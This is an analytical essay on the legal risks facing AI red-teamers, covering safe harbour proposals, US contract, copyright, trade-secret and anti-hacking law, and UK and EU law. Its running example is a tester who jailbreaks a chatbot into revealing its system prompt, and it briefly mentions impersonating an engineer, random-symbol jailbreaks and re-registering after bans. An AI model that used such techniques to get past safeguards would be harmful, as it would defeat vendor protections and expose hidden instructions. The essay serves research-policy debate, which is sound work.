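Under Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the provider to give access. The provider therefore cannot keep official evaluators out by forbidding tests in its terms of use. But the article does not protect researchers whom the Commission has not appointed, even if they work carefully.

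### A legal and a technical safe harbour

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two voluntary promises, one about lawsuits and one about accounts, rather than wait for legislation.

Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to threaten or sue good-faith researchers who followed its disclosure rules. It would treat their work as authorised under the CFAA, waive conflicting terms and speak up for them if someone else sued. HackerOne's 2026 statement closely resembles this half of the proposal. Longpre and colleagues thought the most important condition was that the company should not have sole discretion to decide who had acted in good faith.

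In return, the researchers would agree to test only systems within the programme's scope, report flaws promptly, and avoid disrupting the service or violating anyone's privacy. If a flaw exposed other people's data, they would stop testing, report it and delete their copies. They would keep flaws confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The technical safe harbour concerns accounts. A company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, and would restore any that it had wrongly suspended. The difficulty is that a vendor's software may see the same prompt from a researcher and a criminal. Longpre and colleagues suggest that researchers register their plans in advance, giving their names, institutions, account details, sensitive topics and timetable. If the software later flagged an account, the company would handle it in stages:

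1. It would look for a registered plan, and could suspend the account if there was none.
2. If it found one, it would check the researcher's affiliation, compare the flagged prompts with the plan, and look for breaches of the disclosure rules.
3. If it still had concerns, it could suspend the account and explain why to the institution or the supervisor.
4. The researcher could appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, within a fixed time such as 30 days.

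Alternatively, universities or other trusted bodies could choose the researchers, give them access through traceable keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. This would reduce the vendor's workload and its influence over who gets access. But Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor could defeat the purpose by working with only a few partners or leaving out its critics.

The registration scheme might also exclude artists who work alone, because its first check is for affiliation with a recognised academic or research institution. Yet one of the examples behind the proposal is an artist whose account Midjourney repeatedly suspended after he and a colleague showed that its image generator copied existing works.

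### Evidence that legal risk deters researchers

Much of the evidence comes from the researchers' own accounts. Longpre and colleagues report informal discussions among themselves and others in the field. Some researchers waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a method before using it. Some had reason to choose milder subjects, such as harmful text instead of harmful images. Some shared findings only with close contacts. Many tested Meta's Llama models, which they could run on their own computers without risking suspension by a vendor.

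"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research, Midjourney most often. It omits most of the details to protect the people involved. One artist's suspensions cost him hundreds of dollars in lost fees, and Midjourney banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for him to open new accounts. Midjourney's terms at the time said that if users knowingly infringed copyright and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You".

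This evidence shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The paper notes that its sample left out everyone who had decided not to do such research, including people too worried about the law to begin. That would make deterrence look rarer than it is. On the other hand, people whose accounts were suspended have more reason to join such a discussion than people who never had trouble with a vendor. OpenAI's enforcement was often lax, and researchers published many jailbreaks despite the companies' terms.

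Researchers' fear of losing an account is better supported by the evidence than their fear of a lawsuit. Most of the examples involving AI companies are account suspensions, and a researcher who loses an account may be unable to continue other projects that depend on it. A vendor's promise not to sue therefore doesn't remove the more immediate threat if the vendor can still close the account.

Social media offers a closer example of legal fear. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report in which more than 100 researchers said they had stopped studying X because they feared that Elon Musk might sue them. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate that year. A lawsuit by an AI company against a well-known tester would probably have a similar effect, but the example does not show how many people the present legal uncertainty deters.

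### The case against a safe harbour

A vendor's most obvious worry is that malicious users will claim to be researchers. Someone who wants a recipe for a nerve agent can say he is testing the safeguards, and the prompts alone may not prove otherwise.

Supporters of a safe harbour reply that protection would depend on what a person did, not on what he called himself. Somebody who got a dangerous recipe from a model, kept it and reported nothing would not meet the conditions, and the vendor could still sue him. Longpre and colleagues add that dishonest users ignore the terms anyway, so strict enforcement may mainly discourage people who would have reported weaknesses.

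A good-faith standard works well for lawsuits, because a court can judge the tester's conduct afterwards. It works less well for account suspensions, because a vendor has to decide whether to cut off a suspicious user who is still sending prompts, and it cannot take back answers the user has already read. Registering testers in advance would help with the most serious subjects, but it would exclude people who have no institution to vouch for them.

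It is also hard to decide who counts as a good-faith researcher. Pathway Medical's co-founder might have called his prompts a comparison of two medical chatbots, while OpenEvidence called them theft. The New York Times tested ChatGPT for a lawsuit in which it seeks damages. A watchdog may hope its report will embarrass the vendor, and a security researcher may hope for a reward. A rule that required pure motives would exclude many useful tests, and if the vendor alone decided who qualified, it could exclude tests it disliked.

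Rules about conduct are easier to apply than rules about motive. A court or an independent reviewer can check whether the tester reported the flaw, stayed out of other people's accounts and stopped when she found private data. Such rules would reduce arguments about what she intended, though some disputes would remain.

A good-faith researcher who publishes a working jailbreak makes it available to everyone, and the same prompt may work on other vendors' chatbots. The proposed 90 days of confidentiality give the vendor time to fix the problem. This arrangement is common for ordinary software but suits chatbots less well, because a vendor may block one wording of the prompt and leave the underlying weakness in place. Bounties with non-disclosure agreements better limit the spread of jailbreaks, but they also let the vendor control what the public learns about its product.

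Longpre and colleagues believe that the benefits of wider testing outweigh the risk of misuse, but they acknowledge that the counterarguments need fuller treatment and the trade-offs need more empirical study. The balance probably differs by subject. A vendor has good reason to be careful about who tests a chatbot's knowledge of biological weapons and what they publish. It has much less reason to worry about a report that its chatbot gives dangerous dieting advice, because the report wouldn't teach anyone how to attack other people. Yet Anthropic's public bounty excludes both kinds of finding, and OpenAI's accepts reports of dangerous dieting advice only at the company's discretion.

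## Other laws that reach testers

In April 2022, hiQ Labs persuaded the Ninth Circuit that copying public LinkedIn profiles was probably not unauthorised access under the CFAA. That November, a federal trial judge ruled that LinkedIn's user agreement prohibited both the copying and the fake accounts that hiQ's contractors had opened. The companies then agreed to a judgment of $500,000 against hiQ. A tester with a good defence to a CFAA claim can likewise be liable for breaching a vendor's terms. Her risk also depends on which country or state she and the vendor are in.

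Suppose the woman with the drug question next gets the chatbot to repeat its real system prompt. She uses her own account under her real name, but when she signed up she ticked a box accepting terms that forbid extracting the prompt. She reports the leak to the vendor and does not publish it.

### Breach of contract

Terms of use bind a user only if she agreed to them. American courts generally ask whether the website gave reasonable notice of the terms and whether the user did something that showed agreement. Ticking a box marked "I agree" normally meets both conditions. Merely linking to the terms at the foot of the page, a practice lawyers call browsewrap, usually does not.

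Terms of service can bind a user who actually knows about them, even if the notice was poor. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), the federal appeals court in New York held a company to terms it had never clicked to accept, because it saw them with every answer from a database and kept sending queries. A tester who writes in her log that the vendor prohibits red-teaming creates similar evidence against herself.

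OpenEvidence claimed in its terms to bind everyone who used its medical chatbot, registered or not. Pathway Medical replied that unregistered visitors were never asked to accept the terms, and that such terms are unenforceable under Massachusetts law. Pathway relied on a case that Uber lost in 2018, but the customers in that case had registered, and Uber lost because the link to its terms was too hard to notice. The case gives stronger support to a visitor who never saw the terms than to Pathway's co-founder, who had opened an account.

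The woman who extracted the system prompt has almost certainly broken her contract, but the vendor will find it harder to show what the breach cost. Contract damages are meant to put the vendor where it would have been if she had kept her promise, and it still has its prompt and a working chatbot. Pathway said it had asked OpenEvidence what economic harm the prompts had caused, and that OpenEvidence ignored the question.

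The vendor might claim the cost of its engineers' time if that cost was a foreseeable result of the breach. Contract law has no $5,000 threshold, so a vendor that can prove only $1,200 of reasonable costs may still sue for that amount. In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, so such a suit is a poor investment unless the terms make the loser pay both sides' fees or the vendor mainly wants a court order to stop the tester.

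Some companies' terms fix the damages for a breach in advance. Since November 2024, X's terms have set damages of $15,000 per million posts for anyone who collects more than a million in a day. Courts enforce such clauses if the sum is a reasonable forecast of the harm, but not if it is a penalty. A vendor could try a similar clause for automated prompts and point to the cost of running the model. It would struggle to justify a large fixed sum for one leaked system prompt.

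### Circumvention under § 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a film disc. A copyright owner who wins can ask for $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention without proving harm. If a court treated each of 4,000 jailbreak prompts as a separate act, the minimum award would be $800,000.

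Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions, on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) deals with a petition from Jonathan Weiss, who wanted an exemption for research into bias in generative AI. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council and a group of academics supported him and asked for the exemption to cover research into other harmful outputs too. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research.

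The Register recommended refusing the exemption, largely because she thought § 1201 did not forbid the research. Under the statute, a measure "effectively controls access" only if a person ordinarily has to apply information, a process or a treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to gain access to the work. She applied this definition to three obstacles that researchers had described.

A login plainly qualifies as an access control under § 1201, because the user has to supply a password or another credential. But a researcher who opens a new account after a ban supplies a valid credential, and most federal trial courts have held that using valid credentials is not circumvention, even without permission. The Register of Copyrights agreed, adding that she was not approving the conduct. Her view helps a banned tester under § 1201, but *Power Ventures* still applies to the tester under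 the CFAA.

Rate limits, which cap how many prompts a user can send in a given time, did not qualify because they require a user to refrain from doing something, whereas the definition concerns something she must apply. One way researchers deal with these limits is to make their software wait longer after each error message. The Register considered this closer to obeying the limit than to evading it, and noted that OpenAI's own documentation explains how to do it.

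She also didn't think a chatbot's safeguards met the definition, whether they were separate filters, system prompts or refusals learned in training. Users need no key to get an answer, and a "near infinite variety of prompts" will pass the filters. The line between blocked and permitted requests is also imprecise. In one test of 200 requests, a moderation tool blocked 97% to 99% of the harmful ones and 2% to 5% of the helpful ones.

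Even if a safeguard were an access control, she doubted that a jailbreak would circumvent it. The evidence did not show that the system processes a jailbreak differently from any other prompt, or that a jailbreak disables anything. She thought strings of seemingly random symbols came closest to traditional circumvention, but that even they might bypass a model's training no more than a cleverly worded question does. She had similar doubts about fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data), because it can weaken a model's safeguards by accident.

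The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises on these exemptions, agreed with her about new accounts and rate limits but disagreed about what the woman did. In its view, using a jailbreak to obtain a system prompt that the model was trained not to divulge is circumvention.

The Register answered NTIA briefly by referring back to her general reasoning, which fits this case less well than others because countless prompts produce an acceptable answer but only a few produce the system prompt. The statutory definition is a stronger reply, because a refusal withholds the text without asking the user for a password or any other information that would unlock it with the owner's authority. On balance the Register's reading seems better, though a vendor can now cite a federal agency's opinion against it.

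The researchers also failed to persuade the Register that § 1201 was holding them back. Longpre and colleagues had acknowledged, in the paper proposing a safe harbour, that legal protection alone would not prevent account suspensions, and she cited this against the petition. She also pointed to the artist whom Midjourney had banned. He opened two more accounts and finished his project, and the evidence did not show that he had faced a § 1201 claim. She thought an exemption might even do harm by implying that similar research not covered by one was illegal.

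NTIA had asked her to at least read the existing security research exemption as covering some of this work, but she declined. That exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or permission from the computer's owner, so it would rarely help people testing a chatbot on the vendor's servers anyway.

The Librarian accepted the Register's recommendations in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems* (2024), which took effect on 28 October. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, whose allies had campaigned for the exemption, welcomed the reasoning because researchers threatened with a § 1201 suit can now cite it. The Center also warned that breaking encryption for AI research unrelated to security probably remains illegal.

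That reading is fair but slightly too optimistic. The Register repeatedly limited her findings to the evidence before her and used phrases such as "does not appear". Judges can give her opinion weight, but they decide for themselves what the statute means. Pathway relied on her opinion in its defence, but OpenEvidence dropped the case before a court ruled on the point.

Pathway also argued that circumvention is illegal only if it leads to copyright infringement. The federal appeals court that hears patent cases has taken that view, but the Ninth Circuit rejected it in 2010, in a case about software that played *World of Warcraft* automatically. Testers sued in California therefore cannot rely on that argument, even if quoting a few lines of a system prompt would be fair use.

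The U.S. Copyright Office is considering the next round of exemptions. According to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions closed on 24 August 2026, and in October the office sorted the proposals into ten classes. Supporters' comments are due by 7 December and opponents' by 22 February 2027. Gayed (2026), in *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One*, describes six of the classes, which concern captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, video games and repair. None of the six is about AI research. The office intends to renew the security research exemption in its current form, so its condition about devices and permission would last until October 2030.

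### Ziff Davis and the robots.txt file

A court considered a related question in December 2025, this time in a suit against OpenAI. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and Mashable, had put robots.txt files on its websites, listing the pages that automated programs should not visit. It alleged that OpenAI's program ignored these instructions and copied its articles, and that this violated § 1201.

Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December. In passages that Barry Sookman quotes, Stein compared a robots.txt file to a sign asking visitors to "keep off the grass", which does not control access to a lawn. A program needs no password or special process to read the page. It only has to ignore a request, which is not circumvention.

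Ziff Davis tried again with more detail. It alleged that reputable programs obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had encouraged websites to rely on it, and that OpenAI had then reconfigured its own program to ignore it. Three days after the first ruling, Stein held that the new version would fail too, because the file works only if a program's builder chooses to make the program comply.

OpenAI, which had accused The New York Times of hacking ChatGPT, won a ruling that testers can use against vendors. The ruling defeats any argument that a ban in the terms of use is itself a technological barrier. It helps less when a model refuses a request, because a refusal keeps the answer from the user until she finds another way to ask, whereas a robots.txt file leaves the page available to anyone who ignores it. Stein also rejected Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI, because federal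 copyright law displaces state claims that amount to a complaint about copying. A vendor that brought such a claim over a copied system prompt would face the same problem.

### Is coaxing out a system prompt "improper means"?

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it. A person misappropriates a trade secret if she acquires it when she knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it by "improper means". Using or disclosing a trade secret is also misappropriation in some circumstances.

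Many system prompts would fail this definition. An instruction to be polite and discuss only cookery is worth little to a competitor, though a long prompt that took months to refine may be worth a good deal. Pathway Medical complained that OpenEvidence had called its own prompt a "blueprint" and a "brain" without identifying what in it deserved protection. A vendor also has to explain why its precautions were reasonable if a customer could defeat them with one sentence. The security guidance against treating system prompts as secret helps a tester more here than under the CFAA, because it bears directly on what a careful company would do.

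The statute's examples of improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation and electronic espionage. It expressly permits reverse engineering, which means working out how a product operates by studying it. Recovering a system prompt by questioning the model could count as either improper means or reverse engineering.

The vendor's best precedent may be *E.I. duPont deNemours v. Christopher* (1970). Photographers flew over a half-built chemical plant and took pictures that could reveal a secret process. They broke no aviation law and did not trespass, but a federal appeals court held that the flight could still be improper because the company could not reasonably have been expected to put a roof over a building site. On that reasoning, a vendor can argue that the customer used a trick against which the vendor had no affordable defence, without having to prove any hacking.

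In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), another appeals court considered the case of a Compulife competitor that had used a program to copy millions of insurance quotes from a public website. Anyone could lawfully look up a quote, but the court held that taking so many by machine might be improper. A tester who sends thousands of automated requests to reconstruct a hidden document store looks more like that competitor than one who extracts a single prompt by hand.

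The customer can answer that she studied the product by using it in the ordinary way, through the box provided for questions. The terms of use alone probably do not change this. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal trial judge in Los Angeles held that reverse engineering did not become improper means under California's trade-secret law just because a licence forbade it. The photographers also had no relationship with the chemical company, whereas the vendor invited its customer to use the software that showed her the text.

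Deception about identity would weaken that answer considerably. Posing as a doctor to reach a restricted chatbot is misrepresentation in the ordinary sense. Telling a chatbot a false story is harder to classify. If a user claims to be the vendor's engineer and the claim works, she has made a false statement, but only to a machine. Courts have not settled whether that counts as misrepresentation, and a judge might reasonably decide that it does because she lied to get a company's secret.

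Pathway argued that it had acquired nothing and that the civil statute does not cover failed attempts. It did not argue that its questions were proper means. The criminal law on trade secrets does cover failed attempts, but only if the person intended to benefit someone other than the owner economically. The woman who got the real prompt cannot argue that she acquired nothing. Her strongest points are that she used her own name and did not pass the prompt to anyone else. Publishing the prompt would destroy the secret, and for a valuable prompt that could cost far more than a breach of contract. A court can double the damages if the misappropriation was wilful and malicious.

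If the prompt contains an instruction that looks illegal, such as telling the chatbot to mislead customers about refunds, the tester can reveal it more safely by disclosing it in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The statute protects a person who discloses a secret this way solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who posts the secret online.

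European law is more explicit. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 lets a person acquire a secret through "observation, study, disassembly or testing" of a product available to the public. But a person who lawfully has the product can lose that freedom if she has a valid legal duty to limit what she acquires, and a vendor would rely on its terms of use to establish that duty.

### California's Penal Code § 502

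California's anti-hacking statute, Section 502, matters to testers outside the state because many AI companies have their headquarters in California. The statute treats a person who reaches a computer across a border as having accessed it in both places, so a tester in Ohio can face a claim in California.

The statute covers anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of" data from it. Unlike the CFAA, it seems to cover a user who accessed only the parts of a system open to her but took data without permission.

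In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), a Los Angeles police sergeant had searched official databases on behalf of a private investigator. The Ninth Circuit threw out his CFAA conviction, for reasons the Supreme Court later adopted in *Van Buren*, but held that misusing data after logging in with a valid password could violate California Penal Code § 502. The same search can therefore be lawful under the CFAA and a crime under § 502.

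Three years later the court set a limit in *Oracle v. Rimini Street*. Rimini, which maintained Oracle's software for other companies, downloaded files with automated tools that Oracle's terms prohibited. Its clients were entitled to the files. The court held that taking data by a forbidden method does not violate § 502 if the person is generally allowed to take it.

This distinction is very useful to most testers. Someone who sends 10,000 automated questions about public facts has used a forbidden method to get answers the vendor gives everybody. The woman with the system prompt has a harder case, since the vendor allowed nobody to take that text by any method. She can argue that the chatbot gave her the text and that a term of use should not decide what is a crime. Some trial judges have required a technical barrier before finding a lack of permission, although *Christensen* makes that position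 hard to maintain.

A civil claim is also easier to bring under § 502 than under the CFAA. The owner must show some damage or loss, but it doesn't have to reach a minimum amount. The owner can recover the reasonable cost of checking whether anyone altered its systems, and a court may award legal fees, as well as punitive damages for malice or fraud. The owner must still show that the defendant gained access, and Amazon's California claim against Perplexity failed on this point.

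### The UK's Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence if she makes a computer perform any function in order to gain access to a program or data, the access is unauthorised, and she knows it is. The maximum sentence is two years. The Act applies if either the person or the computer is in the UK, so it covers someone in Leeds who tests an American chatbot.

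The Act defines access broadly enough to avoid much of the American debate about entering an area. A person secures access to data if she has it "output from the computer", including by having it displayed. A system prompt that appears in the chat window fits those words exactly. A harmful answer that the model composes as it responds fits less well, because the data has to be "held" in a computer. A prosecutor could argue instead that the user made unauthorised use of the program.

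Under British law, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent to access "of the kind in question" from someone entitled to give it. In 1999 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, applied this to an American Express analyst. Her login opened every customer's account, but her employer had authorised her to view only those assigned to her. The judges held that viewing the others was unauthorised even though no technical barrier prevented it. The ruling favours vendors on a question that *Van Buren* left open for American courts.

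A prosecutor could therefore argue that the vendor consented to questions but not to the extraction of its prompt. The woman would reply that a company that offers a chatbot to the public consents to whatever the chatbot shows. That argument may fail if her log shows that she knew extraction was forbidden, although the log might help her if it shows that she thought the leak was harmless and the term unenforceable.

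Good intentions are no defence. In 2005 a London court convicted Daniel Cuthbert, a security consultant. He had donated to a tsunami appeal, then worried that the website was a fraud and tested it by typing characters into its address that might have opened a different directory. The judge expressed regret and fined him £400.

Researchers have campaigned for years to change this. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that the government was looking at a statutory defence for people who find and share vulnerabilities, provided they observe certain safeguards. Such a defence would suit someone who reports a leaking database, but it might not cover someone who shows that a chatbot recommends lower salaries to women. However, the second person is much less likely to have committed the offence, since she has only read answers the vendor was willing to give.

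The Act creates no right to sue, so a British vendor seeking compensation must bring another claim, such as breach of contract or breach of confidence. Testers in the UK face a wider offence than Americans do, but most of their risk therefore depends on decisions by the police and prosecutors.

### The EU directive, Belgium and Portugal

Directive 2013/40 requires EU countries to punish intentional access "without right" to all or part of an information system, at least where the person infringes a security measure and the case is not minor. Its preamble states that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for criminal proceedings. (Denmark has opted out of the directive.)

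The woman who extracts a system prompt has broken the terms, so the outcome should depend on whether what keeps the chatbot from revealing the prompt is a security measure. A separate filter that searches answers for the prompt's text could plausibly count as one, but a sentence in the prompt telling the model to keep it confidential is a much less plausible candidate.

National courts can be strict about this. In 2024 a German court fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a company's database with a password he had found in readable form inside its software. He was investigating a fault for a client when he discovered that he could see other customers' data. Germany's offence requires a person to overcome protection against access, and the court considered the password sufficient protection even though it was badly kept. The directive also sets only a minimum, so a country may punish access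 that infringes no security measure.

Belgium protects researchers who look for vulnerabilities without the owner's consent. They must act without fraudulent intent or intent to cause harm, and do no more than is needed to show that the weakness exists. The current rules, from 2024, require them to send the organisation and the national cybersecurity centre an initial report within 24 hours of the discovery and a full report within 72 hours. Researchers may publish only with the centre's agreement.

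Portugal adopted its own exemption in December 2025. The researcher must report the vulnerability at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority, seek no financial gain beyond normal pay, and, within ten days of the repair, delete any data she obtained. The exemption does not cover techniques such as denial-of-service attacks, phishing and social engineering.

That last exclusion could cause trouble for chatbot testers. Comparing prompt injection to social engineering helps a tester in an American court, but in Portugal it might take her outside the exemption. She could answer that "social engineering" ordinarily means deceiving people, which is presumably what the legislature had in mind.

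Belgium and Portugal drafted their exemptions for weaknesses in computer security. A leaked system prompt may count as one, particularly if it contains a password, but bad dieting advice almost certainly does not. Neither exemption prevents a prosecutor in another country from bringing charges if the chatbot's servers are there.

The table shows the likely position under each law of the woman who extracted the system prompt, assuming that the law applied to her and that she stopped once she had the text.

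| Law | Likely result | What would make her position worse |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | A breach, with little to recover | Publishing a valuable prompt, or a valid clause fixing the damages |
| DMCA, § 1201 | Probably no violation, though NTIA disagrees | Breaking encryption or defeating a password check |
| US trade-secret law | Uncertain if the prompt is valuable, otherwise no violation | A false identity, or giving the prompt to a competitor |
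| California, § 502 | An arguable violation | Continuing after a warning, or causing costly checks |
| UK, Computer Misuse Act | An arguable offence | Clear evidence that she knew she lacked consent |
| EU, Directive 2013/40 | Probably outside the minimum offence | Getting past a filter built to protect the prompt |
| Belgium and Portugal, research exemptions | Possibly protected if she meets the reporting rules | Publishing early in Belgium, or asking for payment in Portugal |

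### Material that is illegal to create or possess

With some subjects, the main legal risk is the model's output. Sexual images of children, including realistic ones generated by AI, are illegal to make or possess in the United States and the UK, and a tester who gets a model to produce one may have committed a serious crime. American law has no general exception for research. It offers a defence to someone charged with possessing fewer than three images who promptly destroyed them or reported them to the police, but this is too narrow to protect a programme of tests. A vendor's permission does not make the images legal. In November 2025 the UK government proposed an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to check whether models can generate such images, under conditions meant to keep the material secure.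 The ordinary criminal law would still apply to an independent tester without that authorisation. She can test whether a chatbot refuses to discuss the subject in harmless terms, but she should not send a request whose success would be a crime.

Written instructions can raise a similar problem in the UK. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect or record information likely to be useful to a terrorist, which could include a bomb recipe saved in a tester's log. The Act allows a defence of reasonable excuse, and since 2019 it has expressly mentioned academic research and journalism. A university researcher with a written plan could probably rely on this defence, but someone testing chatbots at home for a bounty would have to persuade a court that her excuse was reasonable too.
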